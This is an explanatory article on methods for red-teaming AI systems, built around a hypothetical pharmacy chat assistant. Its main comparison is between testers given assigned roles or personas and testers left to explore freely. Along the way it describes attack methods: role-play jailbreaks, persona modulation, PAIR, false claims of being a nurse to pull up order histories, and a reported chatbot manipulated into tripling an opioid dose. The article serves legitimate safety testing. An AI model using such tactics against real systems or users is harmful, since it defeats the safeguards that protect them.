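# Assigned adversarial roles versus free exploration for discovering AI failure modes

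## What is the difference between assigned roles and free exploration?

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, so that its makers can understand the failures and fix them. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s was using a "red team" to model how the Soviet Union would behave and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Members of the original red team therefore had to think like one particular opponent. AI companies now use the term for almost any attempt to draw bad behaviour out of a system, and many of their testers don't imitate anyone. Whether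 testers find more when they have someone to imitate matters to anyone planning a test, because the instructions must either assign a role or leave it out.

Most of the AI systems being tested run on a large language model, a program that responds to text with text. The tester writes a prompt, which is any input to the model, such as a question, an order, or a pasted document. The target model, the AI system under test, returns a response. Either the tester or a judge model, a second AI model that grades the target's responses, then decides whether the response was a failure.

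Developers want this testing to produce a list of failure modes, the distinct ways in which a system goes wrong. One failure mode can cause many bad responses. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to test versions of ChatGPT on realistic clinical cases. They collected 1,504 responses to 376 prompts and judged 20.1% of the responses inappropriate on grounds of safety, privacy, accuracy or bias. Those roughly 300 responses don't amount to 300 failure modes, since a model that invents one drug interaction will probably invent others in much the same way.

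### A pharmacy's chat assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain is about to launch a website chat assistant that answers questions about medicines, takes repeat prescription requests and looks up customers' orders. The chain hires three testers for a day. In the morning they explore freely, with a login and an instruction to find anything the assistant should not be doing. In the afternoon each tester gets an assigned role, which is an instruction to test as a particular attacker or from a particular person's point of view. One plays a fraudster who wants tablets without a prescription, another a worried parent with a feverish child and a confusing medicine label, and the third the pharmacist responsible for what the assistant told customers overnight.

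Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the red-teaming firm Mindgard got a prescription-renewal company's public chatbot to triple a dose of an opioid painkiller. But the company replied that its programmes exclude such drugs, whatever appears in the chat.

The morning session is free exploration, in which testers have a general goal but no assigned role, target or procedure. Anthropic, for example, once asked crowd workers simply to "make the AI behave badly" (quoted in Feffer, Qian and colleagues' 2026 paper, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*). The usual argument for free exploration is that nobody can assign a tester to a problem nobody has thought of. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build on such models, therefore recommends starting with open-ended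 testing to uncover blind spots. The testers then list the harms they found, and later rounds of testing use that list and add to it. A company can therefore use both arrangements, but it has to decide how many hours to give each.

### What an assignment can fix

An assignment can specify four things: who is attacking, whose interests are at stake, which harm or component to examine, and which procedure to follow. Studies often change several of these at once and attribute the result to "personas", so it helps to distinguish them.

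The fraudster's instructions are an attacker persona. They describe an adversary's motives, skills and goals, and the tester has to work out what such a person would try. In *Medical Malice*, D'addario (2025) defined twelve attacker personas for the Brazilian public health system and had an AI model, Grok-4, write malicious requests in their voices. They include a corrupt administrator, a dishonest patient and a disgruntled employee with access to the computers. They also include a *despachante*, a fixer who sells ways around the waiting list and would be unlikely to appear on a generic list of hackers.

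The worried parent role takes the perspective of a stakeholder, someone who uses the system or is affected by it, rather than an attacker. The tester looks for whatever could hurt that person, because a system can fail even when nobody is attacking it. In an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to a user with no legal background, who acts on it and is fined. When Microsoft tested the new Bing, its search chatbot, the team examined both what a malicious user could do with it and what harmful content regular users might encounter.

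Results can depend on which stakeholder's role the tester takes. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked several models one set of questions from a patient's perspective and another from a doctor's, and had a judge model score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Llama3, a general-purpose model, averaged 1.57 on the doctor's questions and 2.2 on the patient's. Med42, a version of Llama3 with extra medical training, averaged 1.82 and 2.0. The medical version therefore did slightly worse than the original on the doctor's questions and slightly better on the patient's, a reversal that a tester who took only one perspective would have missed. The gaps are small, and the two sets of questions also differ in subject, so this evidence is only suggestive.

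A target assignment specifies the harm, topic or component to test and leaves open whom, if anyone, the tester should imitate. For example, a pharmacy might tell a tester to spend the afternoon on children's doses or on the order look-up. Microsoft advises companies to match targets to testers' expertise, such as by giving cyberattack content to security specialists, and to divide a nearly finished product by feature so that every part gets tested. It also suggests that companies consider swapping assignments between rounds, so that more than one tester examines each harm and the testers stay inventive.

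A procedure fixes the steps a tester follows. The pharmacy could give testers a sheet telling them to take the twenty best-selling medicines, ask for the adult dose of each, then the child's dose, then ask again with the name misspelt. Two testers with the same sheet should write nearly the same prompts, even if they are playing different people. Automated tools often work this way. The program RainbowPlus, which Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) build on in *PersonaTeaming*, starts from a stock of prompts and rewrites them to fit combinations of a risk category and an attack style, such as misspelling. This combines an assigned target with a procedure, but doesn't specify a persona. Deng and colleagues argue that a persona is a different sort of instruction from another risk category or attack style. It is a compressed description of a person, from which the tester has to work out the tone,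 motive and pretext.

In practice the four are combined. D'addario's instructions to Grok-4 contained the twelve personas, seven categories of harm, many local details about waiting times and booking systems, and a line telling the model not to choose the fraud category too often. D'addario added that line to keep the collection from becoming repetitive, which suggests that twelve personas were not enough to guarantee variety. If the collection did come out varied, the reason may be the personas, the list of categories, or that line.

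### The tester's role and the target's role

People use "persona" for two different methods. In one, the tester plays a role, such as the fraudster at the pharmacy. In the other, the tester asks the target model to play a character, hoping it will say in character what it would otherwise refuse to say. This second method is a jailbreak, a way around the model's safety training, and the tester doesn't need an assigned role to use it. Free testers might spend their whole morning on it. A tester playing the worried parent would probably never think of it, because worried parents don't ask a pharmacy's website to pretend to be someone else.

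A character description can be given to the attacker or to the target. *PersonaTeaming* gives it to the AI model that writes the attacks, with characters that include a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In "persona modulation", one of the automated methods that Feffer and colleagues list in their 2026 review, the target receives the description, so a successful attack isn't evidence about whether testers should have roles.

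Giving the tester a role is harder to distinguish from giving the target one when the tester is also an AI model, because both mean asking a model to pretend. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write attacks and judge the responses, and also included it among their six targets, but only the copy that wrote the attacks had a persona. A tester playing a fraudster may also lie to the target, for example by claiming to be a doctor. This gives the target false information about its user but doesn't change the target's own role.

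### The comparison

An experiment to answer this question would have the same testers work on the same version of an assistant for the same number of hours, changing only whether they have assigned roles or explore freely. The experimenters would then count the distinct failure modes found under each arrangement and grade their severity, meaning how much harm each would do in real use.

The pharmacy's day comes close to this. But by the afternoon the testers have the advantage of knowing the assistant and the disadvantage of having already found its easiest failures, so if the afternoon goes better or worse, the order of the sessions may be the reason. A second team of three could take the roles first and explore freely after lunch, and the pharmacy could average the two teams' results, though testers assigned a role involving a feverish child would still have it partly in mind when they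 explored freely. Bringing in a real pharmacist for the afternoon would also confuse the comparison, because the team's expertise would change along with the assignment.

Assigning three different roles also divides the work between three people, and any division might reduce repetition. To find out whether imagining a fraudster adds anything, the pharmacy would need another session in which the testers are given targets but no characters. One would test prescriptions, one children's medicines, and one drug interactions.

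Assigned roles could plausibly help testers find more varied failures. Three people left alone with the assistant will probably try the same obvious things first, while testers playing a fraudster and a parent will start differently. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues described testers who were short of time and kept returning to one risk area because it was easy to get harmful output there. A role can also start people off somewhere unfamiliar. When eleven industry practitioners tried an interactive version of *PersonaTeaming*, Deng and colleagues found that it led them to attack directions they would not have come up with by themselves, although the tool offered AI-written suggestions as well as personas, and either could have been the cause. But a role can also lead testers to ignore attacks that don't fit it. CSET compares red-teaming to a bank that hires people to break into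 its own vault. A team equipped with lockpicks and rope to play cat burglars will learn little about whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door. Testers may also play a stereotype, such as a fraudster from a film, which would teach a pharmacy little about real fraudsters. AI testers can have the same problem, as Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which personas brought out stereotyped behaviour in language models.

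AI agents, programs that can carry out a task with little supervision, now do much of this testing, so the question applies to them as much as to people. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. Of those that could run tests directly, more than half included AI scorers and none explicitly provided for human scoring.

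AI testers make the comparison easier in one respect. An agent can begin each run with no memory of the last, so the order of the sessions doesn't matter, and an experimenter can count attempts, whereas the pharmacy had to count hours. In an experiment of this kind, Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model, its method of attack and its settings fixed, changed only the instructions, and sent the resulting attacks to five target models.

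Free exploration is harder to find among AI testers than among people. Instructions for people usually open by stating an objective. The same review found that instructions for AI testers typically open with "You are" and a role, which may be as thin as "expert red-teaming assistant". A job title without motives or skills is barely a persona, but it still gives the tester a minimal role. The comparison group in *PersonaTeaming* also has some direction, because it uses RainbowPlus without personas, and RainbowPlus already supplies a risk category and an attack style. Such an experiment can measure what a persona adds to a target assignment and a procedure, which may be more or less than it would add for a tester with only a general goal.

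## How can we tell whether a method found more distinct failures?

Most studies of automated red-teaming report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce a failure. This rate doesn't measure how many distinct failures a method found. A fraudster persona that succeeds in 30% of its attacks may have found fewer distinct failures than a tester without a role who succeeds in 20%. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant will reveal anyone's order history to a person who claims to be a nurse. A tester who discovers this can repeat the claim with a hundred customers' names and record a hundred successes, but the pharmacy will have only one problem to fix. Another tester whose hundred attempts produce ten successes, each with a different cause, has found ten failure modes with a success rate of 10%.

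Research on fuzzing shows how large this gap can be. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) took 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small programming utility, and ran them on 812 versions of the utility. When a change to the code stopped an input from causing a crash, the paper attributed that input to the bug the change had fixed. Nearly all the inputs traced back to nine bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for only two. The paper also compared two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast. AFLFast produced many more crashes that looked unique, a difference far too large to be chance, but it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

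A model that succeeds more often can also find less variety. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attempts by AI models to break into the same deliberately weak system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, while Gemini Flash-Lite favoured web attacks and never reused a stolen login. A company looking for every way into its system might therefore prefer the model with the lower success rate. However, many of the 98 paths may pass through the same weak point, so they shouldn't be counted as 98 vulnerabilities.

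### What diversity scores measure

Researchers often report a diversity score alongside the success rate. Deng and colleagues use one minus the single-word version of Self-BLEU, which is roughly the share of one prompt's words that also appear in another prompt, averaged over the set. A diversity score near 0 means the prompts use the same words, and a score of 1 means they share no words.

Two parents might ask the pharmacy's assistant "How much paracetamol can my toddler have?" and "How much ibuprofen can my toddler have?" Six of the seven words match, so the pair scores about 0.14. Yet the questions might expose two different failure modes if the assistant misreads a dosing table for paracetamol and doesn't ask about asthma for ibuprofen. A third parent asks "Is two spoonfuls of Calpol OK for a baby?" Calpol is a brand of paracetamol, so this question might trigger the same misreading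 as the first, but they share no words and score 1. Prompts from one persona also tend to share its vocabulary, which can lower the score even when each prompt has moved as far from its starting point as prompts written without a persona.

Embedding distance handles synonyms better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers can measure how far apart two prompts are, or how far a rewritten prompt has moved from the original. The Calpol question would be close to the first paracetamol question, but so would the ibuprofen question, because embeddings capture what a prompt is about and the cause of a failure lies in the target model. A set of prompts can also be extremely varied by either measure without producing any failures.

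A third approach is to group similar failures into clusters and count the clusters. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,001 real sessions in which people used AI coding agents. An earlier judge model had given 1,033 of them low marks. A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked these for concrete failures and described what had gone wrong, and the researchers clustered embeddings of the descriptions. This is closer to what a developer wants because it groups failures rather than prompts. The clustering produced 538 categories, with fewer than two failed sessions per category on average. Coding agents may fail in that many ways, or the clustering may have split single failure modes into several. The number of clusters depends heavily on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same, and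 a strict enough threshold can make every failure unique.

### When two failures are the same

The cxxfilt researchers had a better rule, which treats two crashes as having the same cause if one fix stops both. Li and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI systems, under which a developer could treat a failure as new only if existing fixes would not have prevented it. The rule suits the pharmacy's order look-up, where an engineer can add an identity check and see which attacks still work. It suits a language model's general behaviour less well, because one round of retraining may remove several unrelated failures, or may stop a failure only for the wordings in the training data.

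Red-teaming researchers rarely have time to fix every failure, so they merge duplicates automatically. In fuzzing, a common shortcut is to group crashes by the last few function calls before the crash. On cxxfilt this produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, 66 times the true number. About 16% of the group labels also covered more than one bug. The bug with only two crashing inputs had no label of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per label could have discarded it as a duplicate. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software inside devices, describes the same two errors. Merging too little favours whichever method repeats itself most, while merging too much hides rare failures, and finding those is much of the case for both roles and free exploration.

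A fixed list of categories doesn't reliably show which failures are distinct either. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has over 900 entries, and a single flaw can fit several of them. *RedCoder* (2025), which covers attacks that get language models to write insecure code, therefore counts any detected weakness as a success, so it measures a success rate rather than the number of distinct failures. The safest way to compare roles with free exploration is probably to pool both groups' failures, hide which group found each one, and have the same people sort them by cause.

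### What a team can expect to find

Once testers have an agreed list of distinct failures, simple probability shows when it helps to give them different roles. Let p be the chance that a particular tester finds a particular failure. The tester misses it with probability 1 − p. If three testers work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), so the chance that the team finds it is:

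1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Averaged over all the failures in the system, this is the share that the team can expect to find, or its coverage.

Suppose three generalists work independently and each have a 0.3 chance of finding any given failure. Together they find 65.7% of the failures on average (1 − 0.7³). Now suppose each tester has a role covering a different third of the failures, which raises the chance of finding a failure in that third to 0.6 and lowers it elsewhere to 0.15. Every failure then has one specialist and two outsiders looking for it, and the team finds 71.1% (1 − 0.4 × 0.85 × 0.85). Each specialist still finds 30% of the failures on average, the same as a generalist, so the team finds more only because its members' findings overlap less.

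If the roles make testers so focused that their chance of finding a failure outside their role falls to 0.05, the team finds 63.9%, which is less than it would find without roles. The break-even point is about 0.07. Failures that belong to nobody's role are a larger danger. The narrowly focused team finds only 14.3% of them, while the generalists find them as often as any others.

| Team of three | Chance in own third | Chance elsewhere | Share found of failures inside the roles | Share found of failures outside every role |
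|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 0.30 | 0.30 | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Specialists | 0.60 | 0.15 | 71.1% | 38.6% |
| Narrowly focused specialists | 0.60 | 0.05 | 63.9% | 14.3% |

The case for roles therefore depends on how well their author anticipated the system's failures. If about one failure in six falls outside every role, even the better team of specialists loses its advantage over the generalists. The same calculation would apply to assigning targets without characters.

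The example overstates the generalists' coverage because it makes every failure equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the failures are easy, and each tester has a 0.55 chance of finding any one of them, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 0.05. Each generalist still finds 30% of the failures on average, but all three mostly find the same easy ones, and the team's coverage drops to 52.6%. Roles would help a great deal if they led someone to the hard half, but much less if all three led back to the easy half. Assigned perspectives don't always separate people as intended. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin had three groups of software reviewers each read from a different perspective, and found no significant difference in which defects the groups covered.

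In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) report measurements to compare with the formula. They tested PAIR, a method in which one AI model writes an attack and refines it after seeing the target's response, with three sets of instructions for the attacking model, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. After one round against Mistral-7B, a small open model, these succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of 100 harmful requests, respectively. At least one set succeeded on 48% of the requests, a figure Maple and colleagues call union coverage.

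They describe the three sets of instructions as complementary because different sets worked on different requests. But the formula gives 48.9% for three independent attackers with those success rates, so the sets overlapped about as much as chance would predict. After three rounds, the individual rates were 53%, 55% and 69%. The combined rate was 88%, below the 93% the formula gives, probably because some requests were hard for all three. The combined figure also comes from three times as many attempts as any one set had. To show that variety helped, an experimenter would have to run the best set three times and find that it succeeded on less than 48% of requests. Even then, the number of distinct failure modes would be unknown, because these figures are shares of requests.

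### Estimating what nobody found

Coverage is the share of a system's failures that a method finds, but nobody knows the total number of failures. A short list of findings may mean that the system is safe or that the search was poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low. Statisticians have two ways to estimate how many failures remain unfound, but each can mislead when testers are assigned roles.

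Capture–recapture comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. In software inspection, the defects one reviewer finds are the marked animals. Suppose one pharmacy tester finds 20 failure modes, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second tester found 5 of the first tester's 20, or a quarter. If that tester finds a quarter of everything, then 15 is a quarter of the total, and the total is about 60. The general formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is:

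total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

The two testers have found 30 different failure modes, so about 30 remain. The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. Douglas Chapman's correction lowers the estimated total from 60 to 55. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, judged Chapman's version the best of six for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

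The calculation assumes that a tester is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other tester found it. Assigned roles break this assumption because they are meant to make testers look in different places. In a system with exactly 60 failures, two of the specialists from the table each find 18 on average and share about 4, which gives an estimate of 80. If they are narrowly focused, each finds 14, they share between one and two, and the estimate rises to about 157. If they share none, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

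Free exploration tends to produce the opposite error, an underestimate. Two generalists facing the mixture of easy and hard failures also find 18 each, but they share about 9, and the estimate falls to 35. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports the same error with real reviewers, software professionals at NASA who had read requirements documents without any set technique. The researchers knew how many defects the documents contained, and the estimates were generally too low, especially with fewer than four reviewers.

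These errors could reverse a comparison. In the example, the generalists found 45% of the 60 failures and the less narrow specialists found 53%, but measured against their own estimated totals, the generalists seem to have found 76% and the specialists 40%. More elaborate models don't remove the problem. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the research on software inspections and found that most evaluations recommended a model in which some defects are easier to find than others, but that model treats all reviewers alike. The most flexible model that Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) describe in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* multiplies each reviewer's general ability by how easy each defect generally is to find. It can't represent a tester who is good at finding prescription fraud and bad at finding confusing labels, working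 with a colleague who has the opposite strengths. Giving two people the same role and comparing their lists would avoid some of this problem, but it would only estimate the number of failures that people in that role could find.

Good–Turing estimation gives the approximate chance that the next observation will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the pharmacy logs 200 failures and 14 of the types appear only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 14 in 200, or 7%. *STADS* (2018) applied the method to fuzzing by treating kinds of program behaviour as species to discover.

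The estimate needs a lot of data to be reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a worst-case guarantee, at 95% confidence, that it is within about 36 percentage points of the truth for 200 observations and about 5 points for 10,000. The real error is usually smaller. Li and colleagues developed a tighter limit that a developer can check after every test, stopping testing once the limit is low enough. On the coding-agent data, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

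Good–Turing estimates also depend on which duplicates the tester has merged. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving paraphrases separate increases the number of types seen once, which makes more seem undiscovered than really is. The main difficulty for this comparison, though, is that the estimate applies only to more testing of the same kind. If a tester playing a fraudster stops finding new failures, that role may be exhausted while the assistant still has many other failures. Li and colleagues' method can allow for a difference between test cases and real use, but only if the developer knows how much more often each kind of task came up in testing, which red-teamers who invent their prompts rarely know. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe a new failure would be.

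### Equal budgets and reliable judges

Even a careful count of failures won't settle the question if one group had more chances to find them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this flaw. In one, a new attack scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. But the new attack produced 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established attack produced a single final response. If each try has only a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 98%.

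Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that made its answers more random. They counted a request as successful if any response was harmful, and the success rate was 0.83. In the other study, the best specialised attack had scored 0.88 on the same model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repetition alone clearly achieved much of what the specialised attacks did.

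A comparison of roles can go wrong in the same way. An experimenter who tries ten personas with ten prompts each should give the tester without a persona a hundred prompts. Even with equal numbers of prompts, the methods may use different amounts of computation, since the automatic version of *PersonaTeaming* also uses a model to write new personas and score how well they suit each prompt. Human testers should probably get equal total time, including the time they spend reading about their role. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures unique, confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, which is closer to what this comparison needs. Experimenters also need to repeat each arrangement several times. On cxxfilt, for example, no single fuzzing run found all nine bugs.

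Chouldechova and colleagues also question what counts as a failure. The 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought that only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied. Everyday personas could make this problem worse, because the assistant often ought to answer a worried parent's questions.

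Judge models also make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. The success rate a judge reports is, on average:

(share of real failures it catches × true failure rate) + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags × true safe rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the reported attack success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses, but catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses.

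The same thing can happen when we compare two ways of testing one system. Some attacks draw rambling or invented answers that judges mistake for harmful ones, and judges could make the same mistake when a persona leads the target to reply with a story. False alarms distort a count of distinct failures even more than a success rate, because mistakes scattered over unrelated responses may each look like a new failure mode. Feffer and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade more than 20,000 responses, and they list their reliance on a single judge as a limitation.

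People can correct the totals by checking some of the judge's decisions separately for each arrangement. Li and colleagues tested one way of doing this on the coding-agent sessions, using trusted labels for a random sample and the judge's labels for the rest. To reach the same 10% threshold, they needed only 896 trusted labels instead of 3,045, but had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

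## What does creativity research say about structure and free idea generation?

Thinking of ways to make a chat assistant fail takes imagination, and psychologists have tested for decades whether people are more imaginative with structure or without it. One common test is the Alternative Uses Task, in which people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) describes three abilities the test can measure: producing many ideas (fluency), moving between different kinds of idea (flexibility) and producing uncommon ideas (originality). For example, someone who would use a brick to build a shed, a wall and a road shows more fluency than someone who would only use it as a drum, but less originality.

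Red teams care about the number, variety and originality of ideas, though not equally. A tester with many ideas but little variety will resemble the one who repeated a single successful claim with a hundred customers' names. Varied ideas should lead to more distinct failure modes, and original ones may reveal failures that every other tester would miss. An instruction that improves one of these qualities can harm another.

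### Why people repeat familiar ideas

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to draw animals from another planet. They could have drawn anything, but most of the animals had features typical of animals on Earth, such as matching left and right sides. *The role of graded category structure in imaginative thought* (Ward, Patterson and colleagues, 2002) notes that science fiction authors and design engineers show the same tendency.

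Ward explained that people take the path of least resistance. They recall a familiar example and alter a few details because that takes less effort than starting from nothing. A free tester at the pharmacy might likewise remember an attack from the news and change the name of the drug. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the tasks in such experiments themselves bring familiar examples to mind, so the results may exaggerate how much people depend on them. That criticism is fair, but it gives little reason to expect more original ideas from red-teaming, because a request to find harmful answers about medicines will also bring stock examples to mind.

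Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *How the group affects the mind*, describe idea generation as a repeated search through memory. In each search, the problem first acts as a cue that activates some related knowledge, and the person then turns that knowledge into ideas. When further attempts produce nothing, the person searches again with a new cue. For someone testing a pharmacy AI, "children's medicines" might bring to mind a feverish toddler, a bottle of syrup and a kitchen spoon. The tester asks about spoon sizes, then about a second dose too soon after the first, then runs out of questions and turns to repeat prescriptions.

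If this model is right, a tester's ideas will come in clusters that depend on what comes to mind first, so testers with similar backgrounds will tend to start in the same places. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, a dissertation on brainstorming, saw this when he asked psychology students how to improve teaching in their department. They had more or less the same complaints and produced very similar ideas.

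A 1968 experiment by Manske and Davis found that ideas became more original as a session went on, and many later studies have found the same pattern. Most experiments on structure last minutes, while the pharmacy's testers have half a day for each arrangement. The extra time may give free testers some of the benefit that structure brings in a short experiment.

### Splitting the problem and supplying cues

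Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, thought that people get good ideas by producing many ideas. If one idea in fifty is excellent, a person who produces twenty has a 33% chance of at least one excellent idea, and a person who produces a hundred has an 87% chance. The evidence fits this quite well. Rietzschel cites two studies in which the total number of ideas correlated strongly with the number of good ones (r = 0.69 and 0.82). If every idea had the same chance of being good, however it was produced, structure would help only by making people produce more ideas.

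Finke, Ward and Smith argued in 1992 that structure can also make each idea more likely to be original, because a restriction that rules out the familiar approach forces people to look for another. Testing this requires measuring originality separately from the number of ideas, which most early experiments on structure didn't do.

Dennis and colleagues (1996) suspected that brainstormers confine themselves to a few parts of a problem without noticing. They found that people who worked through a problem one part at a time produced more ideas, and more good ideas, than people who received the whole problem at once. Coskun and colleagues (2000) also found that splitting a problem raised the number of ideas, both in groups that talked and among people who worked alone and pooled their lists. But as Rietzschel points out, Coskun's team reported only the number of ideas, and Dennis's team reported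 quality only for all the ideas together. Neither study showed whether people went beyond the obvious within each part.

Splitting a problem into parts also gives people information. A tester whose list of parts includes "order look-up" learns that the assistant can look up orders, which a tester exploring freely would have to discover. This is a good reason to give testers such a list, but it is unrelated to how imaginative they are.

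Rietzschel wanted to direct people's attention without changing the task. He had 93 psychology students spend ten minutes listing ways to improve or maintain health. Beforehand, some had answered four questions about their own eating habits, some about hygiene and some about sport. One comparison group answered questions about politics, and another answered none. He disguised the questions as a study of attitudes so that the students wouldn't connect them with the brainstorming.

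The questions didn't significantly change how many ideas the students produced (about 17 on average), but they did change the topics. Food made up 32% of the ideas from students who had answered the food questions, compared with 18% for those who had answered no questions and 22% for those who had answered questions about politics. Hygiene rose from about 2% in the comparison groups to 11%. Since the total didn't rise, the extra ideas on one topic replaced ideas on others.

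The evidence on originality is weaker. Raters scored each idea from 1 to 5. Food ideas averaged 1.44 after the food questions, compared with 1.19 and 1.28 in the comparison groups, and there was a similar increase for sport. Originality did not increase for hygiene or for the students' ideas overall. Rietzschel used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, the food and sport increases would not have reached the usual 5% threshold.

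Hygiene may still be the most instructive topic for a red team. Of the 93 students, 66 had no hygiene ideas. In the comparison groups, the few hygiene ideas scored about 2 for originality, while food ideas scored about 1.2. Questions about hygiene got more people to think about a topic that most had ignored, though they didn't make the hygiene ideas more original. If testers usually overlook the pharmacy's order look-up, simply assigning someone to test it could help more than any clever way of thinking about it.

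Such a cue can greatly narrow the range of ideas. In a second experiment, Rietzschel combined the questions with sample ideas that appeared on screen as students worked. When both concerned food, 69% of the students' ideas were about food, compared with 16% among students who had received neither. The number of ideas again didn't differ significantly. *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups* (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, 2002) compared sample ideas from a few categories with sample ideas from many. According to Rietzschel, people who saw the narrow set produced as many ideas as the others, but from fewer categories and with more in each.

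Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe published the work on cues as *Relative accessibility of domain knowledge and creativity* (2007). In *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (2014), they varied the problem itself, giving some people a narrow problem and others a broad one. The narrow problem led to more creative ideas. But creative ideas on a narrow problem aren't evidence of good coverage, because a person who thinks hard about children's doses will say nothing about prescription fraud.

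A team can get around this by giving each person a different narrow problem, so the finding supports assigning targets. It provides much less evidence about attacker personas or stakeholder perspectives, because nobody in these experiments imagined being someone else. A persona might work as a cue, since "fraudster" brings forged prescriptions and stolen identities to mind, but the words "prescription fraud" would do the same.

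### When structure narrows ideas

Examples are often used to help people generate ideas, but they can lead people to repeat what they have seen. In 1993, Smith, Ward and Schumacher asked people to design new toys or imaginary creatures. Some first saw three examples that shared certain features. All three creatures, for instance, had four legs, antennae and a tail. People who saw the examples used those features in their own designs more often than people who hadn't, even when they were told to make their designs very different from the examples. A briefing that opens with last year's three worst failures could have the same effect on a red team, even if the team is also asked to find something new.

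How binding an instruction sounds matters, as well as what it says. In two experiments by Mohanani and colleagues (2021), with 42 and 34 participants, everyone designed software from the same wishes, which were presented to some as ideas and to others as requirements. People who received "requirements" produced less original but more practical designs. Feffer and colleagues cite this work for a trade-off between how much information instructions supply and how varied the results are. A pharmacy could apply it with little effort by describing a tester's role as a place to start rather than a specification to satisfy.

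Even scenery can narrow people's ideas. *Boosting Creativity through Users' Avatars and Contexts in Virtual Environments* (2023), a review of 21 studies, describes an experiment in which people brainstormed in a virtual world about reducing pollution or increasing tourism. When the world contained objects related to the topic, such as rubbish bins and windmills for pollution, people had more ideas connected with those objects and fewer unconnected ones than in a plain setting.

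A description of a character can do something similar. In a later version of the alien-drawing task, people told to draw a creature with a quality central to humans, such as intelligence, gave it a more human body than people without that instruction. One word was enough to evoke a familiar template. "Fraudster" probably does the same, so a role may change where the path of least resistance begins without getting the tester off it. Three testers who all play the fraudster could easily have the same first ten ideas.

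Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg tried to reconcile the good and bad effects of constraints in a 2019 review of 145 empirical studies. They concluded that a moderate amount of constraint helps creativity and innovation, while too little or too much hurts. This is a sensible summary, but it isn't much use for writing instructions, because nobody can say in advance whether a persona, a list of harms and a two-page procedure add up to a moderate amount.

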